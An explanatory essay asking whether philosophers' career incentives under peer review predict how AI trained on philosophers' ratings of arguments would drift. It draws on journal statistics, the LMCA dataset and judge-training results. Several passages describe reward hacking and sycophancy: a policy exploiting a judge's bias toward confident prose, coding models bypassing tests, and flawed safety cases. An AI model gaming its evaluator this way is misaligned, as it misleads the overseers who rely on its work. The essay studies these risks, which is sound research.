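# Philosophers' career incentives and AI training on philosophical judgments: where the comparison fails

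## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Academic philosophers' careers depend on the approval of other philosophers. A journal usually publishes a paper only after one or two referees who specialize in the subject recommend it to the editor, and hiring and tenure committees then judge candidates by their list of publications. Critics say the field has drifted toward puzzles that matter only to the people who work on them.

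AI developers may soon build a similar arrangement on purpose. Language models can already write philosophical arguments. To improve a model's arguments, a developer can have philosophers rate them, or have a second model imitate the philosophers' ratings, and then adjust the first model to get higher ratings. The same method could produce research on how to keep advanced AI safe, since part of that research consists of arguments and is much closer to philosophy than to engineering.

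Philosophers' careers can show how far an AI trained on philosophers' judgments will drift only if the two processes are alike in whatever determines the amount of drift. Drift here means that work gradually shifts toward what judges approve and away from what makes it valuable. Philosophers have worked for referees' approval for decades, and even if critics are right that the field drifted, it still produced good work. If the processes are alike in the relevant way, the AI should drift about as much as philosophers did, and people should be able to live with the result. This argument starts from something that happened, which is rare in arguments about future AI.

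### Rewards and proxies

A developer might want a model that raises good objections to philosophical positions. The model receives a short text defending utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being, and writes an objection to it. A good objection identifies a real flaw that matters to the position. No instrument measures that, so the developer asks philosophers to rate the objection from 0 to 10. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Referee approval is also a proxy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of this kind for 951 critiques.

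The developer then uses the ratings for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model writes many objections, each objection earns a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model's internal settings so that objections like the high scorers become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers text x with objection y, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, then training pushes up the average reward:

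E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training texts and y from π(· | x)

The soundness of the objection appears nowhere in this expression. It affects training only to the extent that r happens to follow it.

Philosophers read too slowly to score the huge number of attempts that training requires, so developers can hand the scoring to a reward model, whose score for an output serves as the reward. They may train this model on a sample of philosophers' ratings to predict the rating a philosopher would give. Or they may instruct a language model to grade objections against a list of criteria, in which case people call it a judge. The score from a reward model trained on ratings stands in for the philosophers' rating, which itself stands in for the soundness of the objection.

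Proxies tend to get worse when people rely on them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s. In the Goodhart effect, optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the quality it stands for. Suppose the judge adds one point to any objection in confident prose. The untrained model's objections average 5 in real quality and half of them are confident, so the scores average 5.5. This does little harm at first, because an objection that scores 8 is still better than one that scores 4, whatever their tone. But confidence is probably easier to learn than insight, and after some training every objection is confident. The average score has risen to 6, while the average quality is still 5. Quality could also fall if the quickest way to sound confident is to delete the qualifications that made an objection true, in which case the score rises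 as the objections get worse.

This is reward hacking because the policy raises its reward by exploiting an error in how the judge assigns it, instead of writing better objections. The policy need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scored well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term more narrowly, for direct cheating, such as when a coding model bypasses the tests that check its program. He calls output that plays to the evaluator's biases and flaws sycophancy. Both are reward hacking in the wider sense. Philosophy has few tests to bypass, so sycophancy seems the bigger worry there.

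### The human precedent

In *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned graduate students that some philosophical research is like studying chmess, a game he made up and doubted was worth playing. Chmess is chess, except that the king can move two squares in any direction. It has as many provable truths as chess, and they are just as hard to find. People who looked for them would make mistakes for others to correct, and soon there would be a literature on whether Smith was right that Jones's proof fails. Contributing to it might take real brilliance. In one of Dennett's examples from philosophy, a bright student writes a paper on a hot topic, a professor gives it an A, the student's friends encourage each other, and publications follow. In another, an eminent philosopher overstates something slightly, a dozen people attack the overstatement because it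 makes an easy first publication, and then they have to answer one another. The people whose praise the student relies on all have a stake in the research continuing. Dennett suggested asking whether anyone outside philosophy would care about the result, though he granted that some very abstruse topics fail this test and are well worth pursuing.

In "Philosophy Inside Out" (2011), Philip Kitcher made the broader charge that the profession overvalues its "core", areas like metaphysics and epistemology, and he compared much of the work there to a musician's scale exercises. He thought technical questions in physics or biology are worthwhile because researchers answer them and build larger agreements on the answers. In philosophy, he wrote, "as the philosophical questions diminish in size, disagreement and controversy persist", and the questions keep getting smaller until the people working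 on them lose interest. Eklund (2013), in *Trends and Progress in Philosophy*, replied that philosophers may be better at conditional questions than at the big ones. They have not settled whether people have free will, but they may be appreciably closer to agreeing on what the best version of each rival view is.

Dennett blames professors and peers for the trap and never mentions referees. The evidence that referees contribute to it is mostly remarks by insiders. Eklund, who had edited the *Philosophical Review*, observed that editors and referees find it easier to approve confidently of a contribution to an established research programme than of a paper that tries to set its own terms. He was not much troubled by this, and thought that if publications counted for less, pedigree would count for more. Michael Strevens, in *Philosophy as a Science and as a Humanity*, admits that reviewers for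 middling journals find it hard to reject a technically correct paper on a question of no interest. He has also talked to philosophers who know that their published work has limited value, but who need a job. A policy rewarded according to philosophers' ratings could likewise learn to make correct but unimportant points. An objection to one overstated clause in the defence of utilitarianism is easy to write and hard to fault, so a philosopher may rate it well without thinking it important.

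A common reply to the critics is that puzzles that look idle sometimes turn out to be useful. Jaakko Hintikka developed epistemic logic, a formal treatment of claims about who knows what, and economists and computer scientists later found uses for it. Timothy Williamson made this case against Kitcher's later book, *What's the Use of Philosophy?*, and Kitcher (2024), in *Reply to Commentators*, conceded that it has some force, even assuming Hintikka had no interest in helping other fields. He was less impressed by Williamson's other example, the use of the theory of parts and wholes to classify engineering components. He also pointed out that a few lucky cases do not justify letting philosophers work on whatever they like, because the argument depends on how often such successes occur. If they are rare, and if philosophy's job is to help other fields, it would be wiser to encourage philosophers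 to work with those fields directly.

Strevens borrows another defence from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that scientists discover the anomalies that overturn their theories because they are so narrowly absorbed in puzzles. Philosophers' counterexamples might serve the same purpose, although Strevens concedes that philosophy has made nothing like the same progress. The reviewer of Kitcher's book for the *London Review of Books* found something philistine in the demand that philosophy always answer to practical needs. This objection concerns what the proxy is supposed to stand for, since people who disagree about what makes philosophy valuable will also disagree about whether it has drifted.

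Philosophers dispute how far the field has drifted, and none of these writers has measured it. The only figures they offer are half-jokes. Dennett told students that if a thousand philosophical flowers bloom, they should expect 995 to wilt, and Strevens cites Sturgeon's Law, which says that 90% of everything is worthless. Even a careful count of worthless papers would not be enough to measure the drift, because one would also have to know what philosophers would have written under different incentives.

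### Conceptual alignment research

Carlsmith is interested in automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems safe and keeping them that way. He thinks there may be a great deal of it to do in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Some of this work is easier to check than the rest. Sometimes researchers can measure improvement with a single number. More often they do what he calls normal science, where they run experiments or check proofs, and experts have a good record of coming to agree. But for some questions, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much when someone has to judge the answer, so evaluators can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, and his standard examples are philosophy and futurism.

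The label depends on how people check the work, not on how hard or abstract the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that falls inside the category. Carlsmith's examples include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about the alignment problem, the first proposals to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, which researchers made before they could usefully test them, and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use.

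Carlsmith cites the human track record as his reason for thinking this work harder to evaluate. Disagreement in philosophy and politics is widespread, and it persists in a way that disagreement in the empirical sciences mostly doesn't. He acknowledges that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, and that a developer only needs to recognise good research to get it out of a model. But he thinks the agreement is patchy enough to be a reason for pessimism anyway. He also notes that people judging a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right, and they rely partly on this evidence in their evaluation. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so a standard of refereeing that is good enough for human papers might be too weak for a model's.

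The consequences of failure also differ. If a group of philosophers spends ten years on chmess, the world loses ten years of their work, whereas Carlsmith warns that if sycophancy puts a critical flaw into a safety case, the people relying on it might not get to try again. He is still fairly hopeful. He argues that AI systems could do a lot of empirical alignment research first, and that some of it could go into finding better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

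### Two possible verdicts

The human precedent understates the risk if someone guided by philosophy's history would expect too little harm from AI trained on philosophers' judgments, and overstates it if they would expect too much. Both verdicts are relative to what happened in philosophy, so neither depends on whether Dennett and Kitcher are right about the field. Someone who thinks philosophy is healthy can consistently say that the precedent understates the risk, and someone who thinks most of it is chmess can say that the precedent overstates it. This is useful because the size of the human drift is unknown. The harm depends on how far the work drifts and how much harm a given amount of drift does, and the precedent could mislead about either.

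Several differences between a career and a training run affect the answer. One is how strongly each process optimises for its proxy. Another is that a philosopher's papers go to many referees who disagree with each other, while a policy may be scored by the same reward model throughout training. Philosophers also have motives besides approval, such as curiosity, and it is not obvious that a trained model has anything comparable. The two processes also differ in the errors they tend to produce and in how those errors can be corrected once somebody notices them. These differences need not all support the same conclusion. For example, a training run might optimise for its proxy much more strongly than any career does, but also be much easier to stop and restart.

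## What feedback shapes a philosopher's work over a career?

A philosopher who keeps submitting papers to journals gets a response every few months, often a rejection without reasons. How much these responses can change the philosopher's writing depends on what they contain.

### One paper's path

Suppose a philosopher who finished her doctorate last year writes an objection to a version of utilitarianism. She tries it out on friends, revises it, and sends it to a well-known general journal. By convention, she can send it to only one journal at a time. An editor may reject it without consulting a referee, which philosophers call a desk rejection. *The Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and desk-rejected 192 of them, after 17 days on average. By July it had accepted one, and another 108 were still in progress. The news site Daily Nous publicised these figures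 in *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), then added a correction because the count leaves out papers that arrived in 2024 and were accepted later.

An older batch gives a fairer picture because nearly all of its papers have been decided. In the comments on that post, David Wallace reported that *Ethics* received 510 papers in 2022 and by April 2024 had accepted 10, with one still undecided. Most journals are less selective. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project, or PJIP (2024), collected 2023 acceptance rates from 50 journals, and the average was 21.1%. That average gives a small specialist journal the same weight as a famous one. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, surveyed editors of general philosophy journals and found an average rejection rate of about 92%, though they counted most requests for revision as rejections.

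If the editor doesn't reject the paper, they have to find referees. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) sent 1,471 invitations in 2024 and got 598 acceptances. Its editors normally want two reports, and getting both took an average of 50 days from the first invitation. Of the 17 journal editors who answered Lee and Schunn, about 63% said they sometimes decide on a single report. In PJIP's data, external review took 95 days on average, compared with 14 days for a desk rejection.

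Authors' own accounts roughly agree with this. The American Philosophical Association (APA) runs a website where philosophers report how journals treated them, and the Blog of the APA's *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project* (2024) covers 1,568 reports from 2019 to 2023. The average wait for a first verdict was 3.22 months, and 15% of authors waited more than six. At the end of 2014, the average was 2.7 months, according to an earlier survey of 43 journals described in the British Philosophical Association's *Journal Survey*.

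Many authors get no comments. In the APA reports, 67% of authors received at least one set, but the journals that gave PJIP their own figures returned comments on only 45% of papers. The two figures cover different journals, and authors who heard nothing useful may also be less likely to fill in a survey. Rates vary widely between journals, with 99% of authors reporting comments from *Synthese* and 26% from *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. *The Journal of Philosophy* usually passes on constructive comments when it has them, but promises them only if it has kept a paper for at least six months.

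The best first verdict our philosopher can realistically hope for is a request to revise and resubmit. Of the 449 first verdicts that authors reported to the APA's page on the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, one was an outright acceptance and 79 were requests for revision. Of the papers resubmitted after a revision request or conditional acceptance, 75% were accepted. The revision often goes back to the referees who asked for it. The online journal *Ergo* prefers to use the same referees again, and its area editor can then recommend only acceptance or rejection. So for a few months she has a written list of demands and knows that the people who made them will probably check whether she met them, which gives her more precise guidance about what to change than she gets at any other stage.

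If a journal rejects the paper, she starts over at another one. She can't resubmit it to *The Journal of Philosophy*, however much she revises it, unless the editors invite her to. Even after a journal accepts the paper, she may have to wait for it to be published. In January 2026, *The Journal of Philosophy* stopped taking new submissions for several months to work through its backlog of accepted papers.

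If a philosopher always has two papers under review, and each verdict takes 3.22 months, she will get seven or eight verdicts a year, or roughly 220 over thirty years. Between 100 and 150 of them will include comments. These estimates are high for most philosophers, since few keep two papers under review continuously for that long.

### How far referees agree

Editors know that referees disagree. In *How to Read Rejection*, Rupert, writing as a co-editor of *BJPS*, advised authors to stop assuming that a manuscript has one level of quality that any expert can see. He prefers to treat each reader as a very noisy measuring device, so two enthusiastic reports make it much more probable that the paper matters than one enthusiastic and one hostile report do.

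Most measurements of noise in peer review come from other fields. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) gives the correlation between different reviewers' scores for the same submission. It was 0.36 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023, and 0.16 at CCN, a computational neuroscience conference. A correlation of 0.36 means one reviewer's score accounts for about 13% of the variation in another's.

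The blog post *Reproducible peer review* reports older counts by Rothwell and Martyn of how often referees agreed at two neuroscience journals. At one journal the two referees agreed on 102 of 179 papers, when chance alone would have produced about 94 agreements. At the other they agreed on 82 of 116, when chance would have produced about 62. Rothwell and Martyn also looked at conference abstracts, each scored by 14 or 16 people. Differences between the reviewers explained 27 to 32% of the variation in scores, while differences between the abstracts explained only 11 to 15%.

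As an editor, Thomas Hurka had the impression that younger referees are tougher. Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of *Ergo*, called this folk wisdom and said he would like to test it. *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (Daily Nous, 2017) reports that he had checked gender and found no significant difference between men's and women's recommendations.

A classic psychology experiment by Peters and Ceci, which Lee and Schunn describe, comes closer to our philosopher's situation. Peters and Ceci took articles that prestigious journals had already published, gave them invented authors at obscure institutions, and sent them back to the same journals. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, compared with 80% of their usual submissions. Because both the referees and the authors' apparent prestige had changed, the result fits noise in acceptance decisions, prejudice, or both.

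Low agreement also has more innocent explanations. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, Lee argues that competent referees can reasonably differ about how to apply the same criteria. In her survey with Schunn, 38% of editors gave some thought to choosing referees with different viewpoints. The philosopher of science Brad Wray also thinks critics of peer review have made too much of low agreement, according to Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*. Opinions are also most likely to split on the papers that reach referees. Rupert and his co-editor sort submissions independently and agree to a very high degree about which to desk-reject, so experts may be good at recognising bad papers but much worse at ranking decent ones.

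This matters to the author whichever explanation is right, because she cannot predict which referees she will get, even if they disagree for excellent reasons. *Does peer review identify the best papers?* describes a simulation in which differences among reviewers made publication depend strongly on luck. Referees may agree somewhat more or less often in philosophy than in the fields where agreement has been measured, but nothing in philosophy editors' accounts suggests that they agree consistently.

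### What an author learns by trying again

Disagreement among referees helps an author who keeps submitting. Suppose our philosopher's paper has a one in ten chance at each journal, and the journals decide independently. After six submissions, the chance that one of them has accepted it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, and she has waited about nineteen months. At less selective journals, where the paper has a one in five chance, six submissions give her a 74% chance. Both figures hold even if the paper never improves. Real decisions aren't fully independent, since a paper with an obvious hole in it will meet the same objection everywhere, but repeated submission still raises her chance of acceptance. Daily Nous summarises a similar observation by Weisberg, that by the time a journal publishes a paper, it has probably been through a few others, and nobody outside those journals can see what their referees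 thought.

So she can exploit the disagreement only by resubmitting until she gets a friendly referee, which doesn't teach her how to please referees in general. Suppose the first referee complained that she neglected a recent book, and she adds four pages on it. If the complaint was a mistake peculiar to that referee, the next one won't care about the book and may find the paper too long. Most of what she learned about the first referee won't help her at another journal.

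Some lessons do carry over, namely those about what referees have in common. An author who has had thirty reports from thirty people will notice if twenty-five of them looked for objections. Lee and Schunn found that a negative report counts for more than a positive one. About 40% of editors said they never or rarely accept a paper that has received a negative review, while only 20% said they don't reject a paper that has received a positive one. Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) presents advice from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who worries that referees too often recommend rejection just because they can think of an objection. He thinks a paper's promise of being significant and widely valued should be enough to get it into a top journal. An author who has noticed the same habit will spend pages answering objections in advance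 and cut the claims that are hardest to defend.

Philosophers discussing the *Journal of Philosophy* figures brought up W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", one of the most famous papers of the twentieth century. Timothy Scriven found it hard to imagine a journal accepting it now, because it is sloppy in many ways. Kenny Easwaran liked to think that as a referee he would have told Quine to shorten the argument about circularity and keep the eye-opening part, the picture of a "web of belief". But he admitted that people find it easier to engage with arguments and ask for more precision. No one can test how referees would have treated the paper, so this is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a preference for argument and precision that an author could learn from almost any referee.

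Some editors, however, want more than correctness. Rupert says that two referees sometimes both recommend minor revisions while making clear, often in remarks meant only for the editors, that they merely failed to spot a major flaw. *BJPS* may well reject such a paper. This partly answers Strevens's worry about correct papers on questions of no interest, though he was worried about middling journals in particular. A journal that can publish only a tenth of its submissions can be this selective. The author may not learn the reason for the rejection, however, if the referees gave it only to the editors.

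### Learning, selection and inheritance

A philosopher learns what journals accept, both from the verdicts on her own papers and from reading what others have published, and writes more of it. *The Journal of Philosophy* recommends that authors look through recent volumes to get a sense of its scope. In a few evenings she can look through more accepted papers than she will write in her life. But she doesn't see the rejected ones. If every paper in a volume opens with a survey of recent literature, she can't tell whether the survey helped, because the rejected papers may have had one too.

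Approval would change philosophy even if no author learned anything from it, because hiring and promotion committees select among authors, largely by their published articles. Journals take this for granted. BJPS reassures authors that hiring committees will count their paper as published once the final draft is online, which happens within a few weeks, long before it appears in print. Philosophers also complain that committees weigh journals by reputation. One philosopher, commenting on figures for the *Journal of Philosophy*, reported losing more than a year at key times on the job market by holding out for a "big" journal. This testimony from people inside the system strongly suggests that articles matter, but it doesn't measure how much one more article helps a candidate.

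When refereeing is noisy, selection by publication count favours people who submit a lot. Suppose one candidate finishes two papers a year, each with a 20% chance of acceptance, and another finishes four, each with a 12% chance because the work is more hurried. The careful candidate can expect 0.40 acceptances a year from first submissions and the hurried one 0.48. If referees could reliably tell the papers apart, the gap between 20% and 12% would be wider and the careful candidate could expect more acceptances. A committee that reads the papers might still prefer the careful candidate, but one with two hundred applications and a few weeks will probably count publications before reading any.

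Students then inherit the topics and standards of whoever got the jobs. In Dennett's example, a professor gave an A to the student's paper on a hot topic. Lee and Schunn argue that training in a discipline teaches people which features of a piece of research to notice, and that the training eventually becomes invisible to them. They found some evidence that philosophers have their own way of judging by comparing reviews of philosophy and psychology papers for the 2007 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, which had no acceptance quota. Reviews of philosophy papers contained just as much praise, but 13% included inflammatory criticism, compared with 7% for psychology. The conference rejected 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. The philosophy submissions may have been worse, and Lee and Schunn did not follow any reviewer through graduate school, so the study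 is better evidence of a difference in culture than of where the culture came from.

Inheritance also affects who the referees are. Half the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey gave some weight to whether a potential referee had already published in the journal. People whose work satisfied earlier referees become referees themselves, so a preference that helped them get in can persist for a long time. In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) examine changes in editorial policy at *Mind* under G. E. Moore and later Gilbert Ryle, and argue that review at philosophy journals has been partisan about philosophical approach. Two referees who share the field's approach can disagree about nearly every paper and still both turn away work from outside it.

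### How standards can fall without anyone cheating

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model to show that incentives can make research worse even if no one tries to game them. The model simulates a population of labs that run experiments. Labs that put more effort into their methods get fewer false positives, which are findings of an effect that doesn't exist, but they also finish fewer studies. Journals favour new positive results, and labs that publish more gain standing. Every so often an old lab closes and a new one opens, which copies the methods of a successful lab with small random changes.

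The labs in the model never adjust their methods to get ahead, but labs that take less care publish more and so have more successors. As a result, effort falls and a growing share of the published findings is false. Smaldino and McElreath also let labs repeat each other's studies, and penalized the lab that published the original when a repetition failed. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model can't be used to estimate how fast any real field has declined, because they chose its assumptions, but it does show that a field can decline even when its researchers are honest and never change their habits.

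The argument applies to philosophy even though most philosophers don't run experiments. It requires only that philosophers differ in their habits, that some habits lead to more publications, that publications lead to jobs, and that students pick up their teachers' habits. Suppose one philosopher in ten writes mostly short replies to other people's papers, and these philosophers publish twice as much as the others and place twice as many students in jobs. If students write the way their teachers did, the ratio of reply-writers to others doubles each generation, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and then 16:9. After four generations, 64% of the field writes mostly replies, even though nobody has changed their mind about what philosophy is for. An academic generation might last fifteen years, so this would take about sixty years, or longer if students got some of their habits from elsewhere, as they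 surely do.

Whether selection leaves the field worse off depends on whether the habit that spreads is a bad one. In the model it is bad by assumption, because less effort produces more false findings and journals cannot tell which findings are false. A philosophy referee, by contrast, has the whole argument on the page and can see a careless inference, which will often get a paper rejected at a journal that accepts one in ten. The importance of a paper's question is much harder to check. Selection in philosophy would therefore probably do less damage to rigour than to which questions philosophers choose, and critics say the field has drifted in that respect.

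Philosophy also has no close counterpart to the penalty for failed repetitions. Other philosophers publish objections to a bad argument, but these objections don't obviously hurt its author. In Dennett's story, the eminent philosopher's dozen critics all have to cite the overstatement they are attacking.

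## How would a model be trained on philosophers' judgments?

To train a policy on philosophers' judgments, a developer needs a collection of rated arguments, a judge trained to predict the ratings, and a training run in which the judge scores the policy's own arguments. Researchers have produced the first two for philosophy. A project that taught a model to propose scientific research ideas seems to be the closest anyone has come to the whole process.

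### Why rate arguments and not conclusions

The main example for philosophy is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that contained 951 rated critiques in 2025. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it. Each entry pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of that text, and at least one expert has rated the critique. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs and students' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version.

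Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, so nobody can mark a model's answer right or wrong. Arguments about it are easier to assess. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is fair if Alice hasn't addressed it, and nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases. They can also agree that it is less central than the objection that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

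Raters can't completely avoid judging conclusions. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists, and the critique is simply that he doesn't, the rater more or less has to decide whether God exists. Other critiques depend on an intuition that a rater may not share. In one example, one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed by the government at birth, and the objection is that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

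### Seven ratings for each critique

One position in LMCA is an argument that people can infer an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises, which supposedly just describe the world, are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is the moral claim that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

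One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise is really a moral claim, because all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs can be true only if people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the raters estimate | "The first premise contains an ought" | "The second premise is a moral claim" |
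|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
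| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The first critique fails because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if she were wrong about Bertie. The critique is clear and concerns something essential, but it doesn't weaken the position.

Strength multiplied by centrality gives the proportion of the position that a critique refutes. A critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the position. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust for things like insight and mistakes. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation written in confused, mistaken prose might get only 0.5.

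Multiplying by centrality partly deals with the worry about correct but unimportant points. An objection to one overstated clause might get 1 for both strength and correctness, but if its centrality is 0.05, its overall score should also be around 0.05. A policy would gain little from nitpicking if the judge learned these ratings well. However, raters estimate how much a critique matters to the position, and none of the seven dimensions covers whether the position itself is important. A complete refutation of a claim about chmess could therefore score 1.0. The people who choose the positions strongly influence whether the policy learns to write about anything worthwhile.

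### Whose judgments these are

LMCA had 442 positions and 1,458 ratings when Cooper and colleagues described it in their paper. In August 2026 it had 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a judge trained on LMCA would mostly learn to predict one person's ratings.

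Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, one person would need over 240 hours to go through the whole dataset once. If a policy wrote 100,000 critiques during training, rating them all by hand would take one person about eight years full-time.

To find out how far experts agree, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Many arose because the raters had read a text differently. Discussion reduced all but three of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. One of the three concerned a critique of a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree on how far the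 proposal had already taken this objection into account.

A model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, LMCA's creators put the ceiling at a correlation of about 0.85. Even a perfect judge of arguments would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. If each expert's errors are independent, two experts' ratings should correlate at roughly 0.85², or 0.72, which is twice the 0.36 correlation between reviewers at the machine learning conference ICLR.

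The comparison with ICLR is loose, since LMCA's raters score short texts against a detailed rubric and can revise their scores after discussion. They also work together, so some of their agreement may come from a shared outlook. A judge could reach the ceiling by learning that outlook, including any errors in it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

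LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the team launched in collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Random guessing scores 0 on the index. The estimated ceiling is 91, based on ceilings of 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the other two tests. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6.

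Scores on the index had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later. DTBench was already nearly saturated. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly, while random guessing gets 40%, as Epoch AI notes.

The LMCA part of the index measures how well models judge arguments, which may differ from how well they write them. To test writing, the team has one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it, using the rubric and existing critiques of the same position with their ratings. The team finds the second model's ratings fairly accurate. The ratings don't count towards the index yet, but a developer could use the same setup to produce rewards.

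### Training a judge

A strong model with a good rubric can still make bad mistakes. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, gave an overall score of 0.9 to a worthless critique claiming that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains an "ought".

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report from August 2026, describes an attempt to fix such mistakes with LMCA's expert ratings. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model than the best commercial ones. They showed it a position and a critique and asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability p(k) to each possible digit k, and the researchers took the average as its rating:

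rating = Σ k · p(k), for k from 0 to 9

The model doesn't write out its reasoning, so each rating takes little compute. The experts also only have to give a number, which is much faster than writing example reasoning for the model to copy.

The researchers then trained the model to spread its probabilities in a bell curve around the expert's rating. The target probability for digit k is proportional to exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²), where μ is the expert's rating on the same scale and σ is the width of the curve. When the expert's rating is 7, training penalizes an answer of 6 much less than an answer of 1. If the researchers had trained the model to match only the average, it could have put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 for a critique rated 4.5.

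The researchers measured success by whether the judge ranked critiques of the same position in the expert's order. Each reversed pair adds the difference between the expert's two scores to the error, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 adds 0.7, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 adds only 0.02. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original each time. It closed about half of the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In one split, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training data. A longer run of twelve passes, using only 262 rated critiques, reduced it to 0.0532, less than half the original error. The researchers conclude that the model already had a lot of unused ability to judge arguments.

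Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by language models and 42 by people. Before training, the judge gave 29% of the model-written ones a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. The original model may have given high scores to critiques because they sounded fluent or confident. But LMCA also used judge models to select model-written critiques, including some that the judges overrated, so these were probably harder than average to recognise as bad.

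To test whether the trained judge had merely memorised the style of bad critiques, the researchers reworded them, and the improvement remained. The results for Mandarin translations were less clear, as the trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five divisions, though longer training seemed to help. These tests show that the judge doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still depend on something superficial that rewording doesn't change, such as the kind of objection.

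Catching all 58 bad model-written critiques is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that overrated 5% of such critiques would still have about a 5% chance of catching 58 in a row. Nobody wrote those 58 to fool the trained judge, whereas a policy trained against the judge is rewarded whenever it finds something that does. The researchers call such training a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on philosophical arguments.

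### Training the policy

The final steps would probably resemble Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training language models. The policy writes several critiques of the same position, and the judge scores each of them. The training algorithm then compares each score rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm makes that critique more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

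Suppose the policy writes four critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia. One makes the correct objection to the second premise, one makes the mistaken objection to the first, and two are vague. A judge that repeats Opus 4's mistake might score them 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the correct and mistaken objections both get +1 and the vague ones get −1. Training improves the policy by making it less vague, but it reinforces the mistaken objection as much as the correct one.

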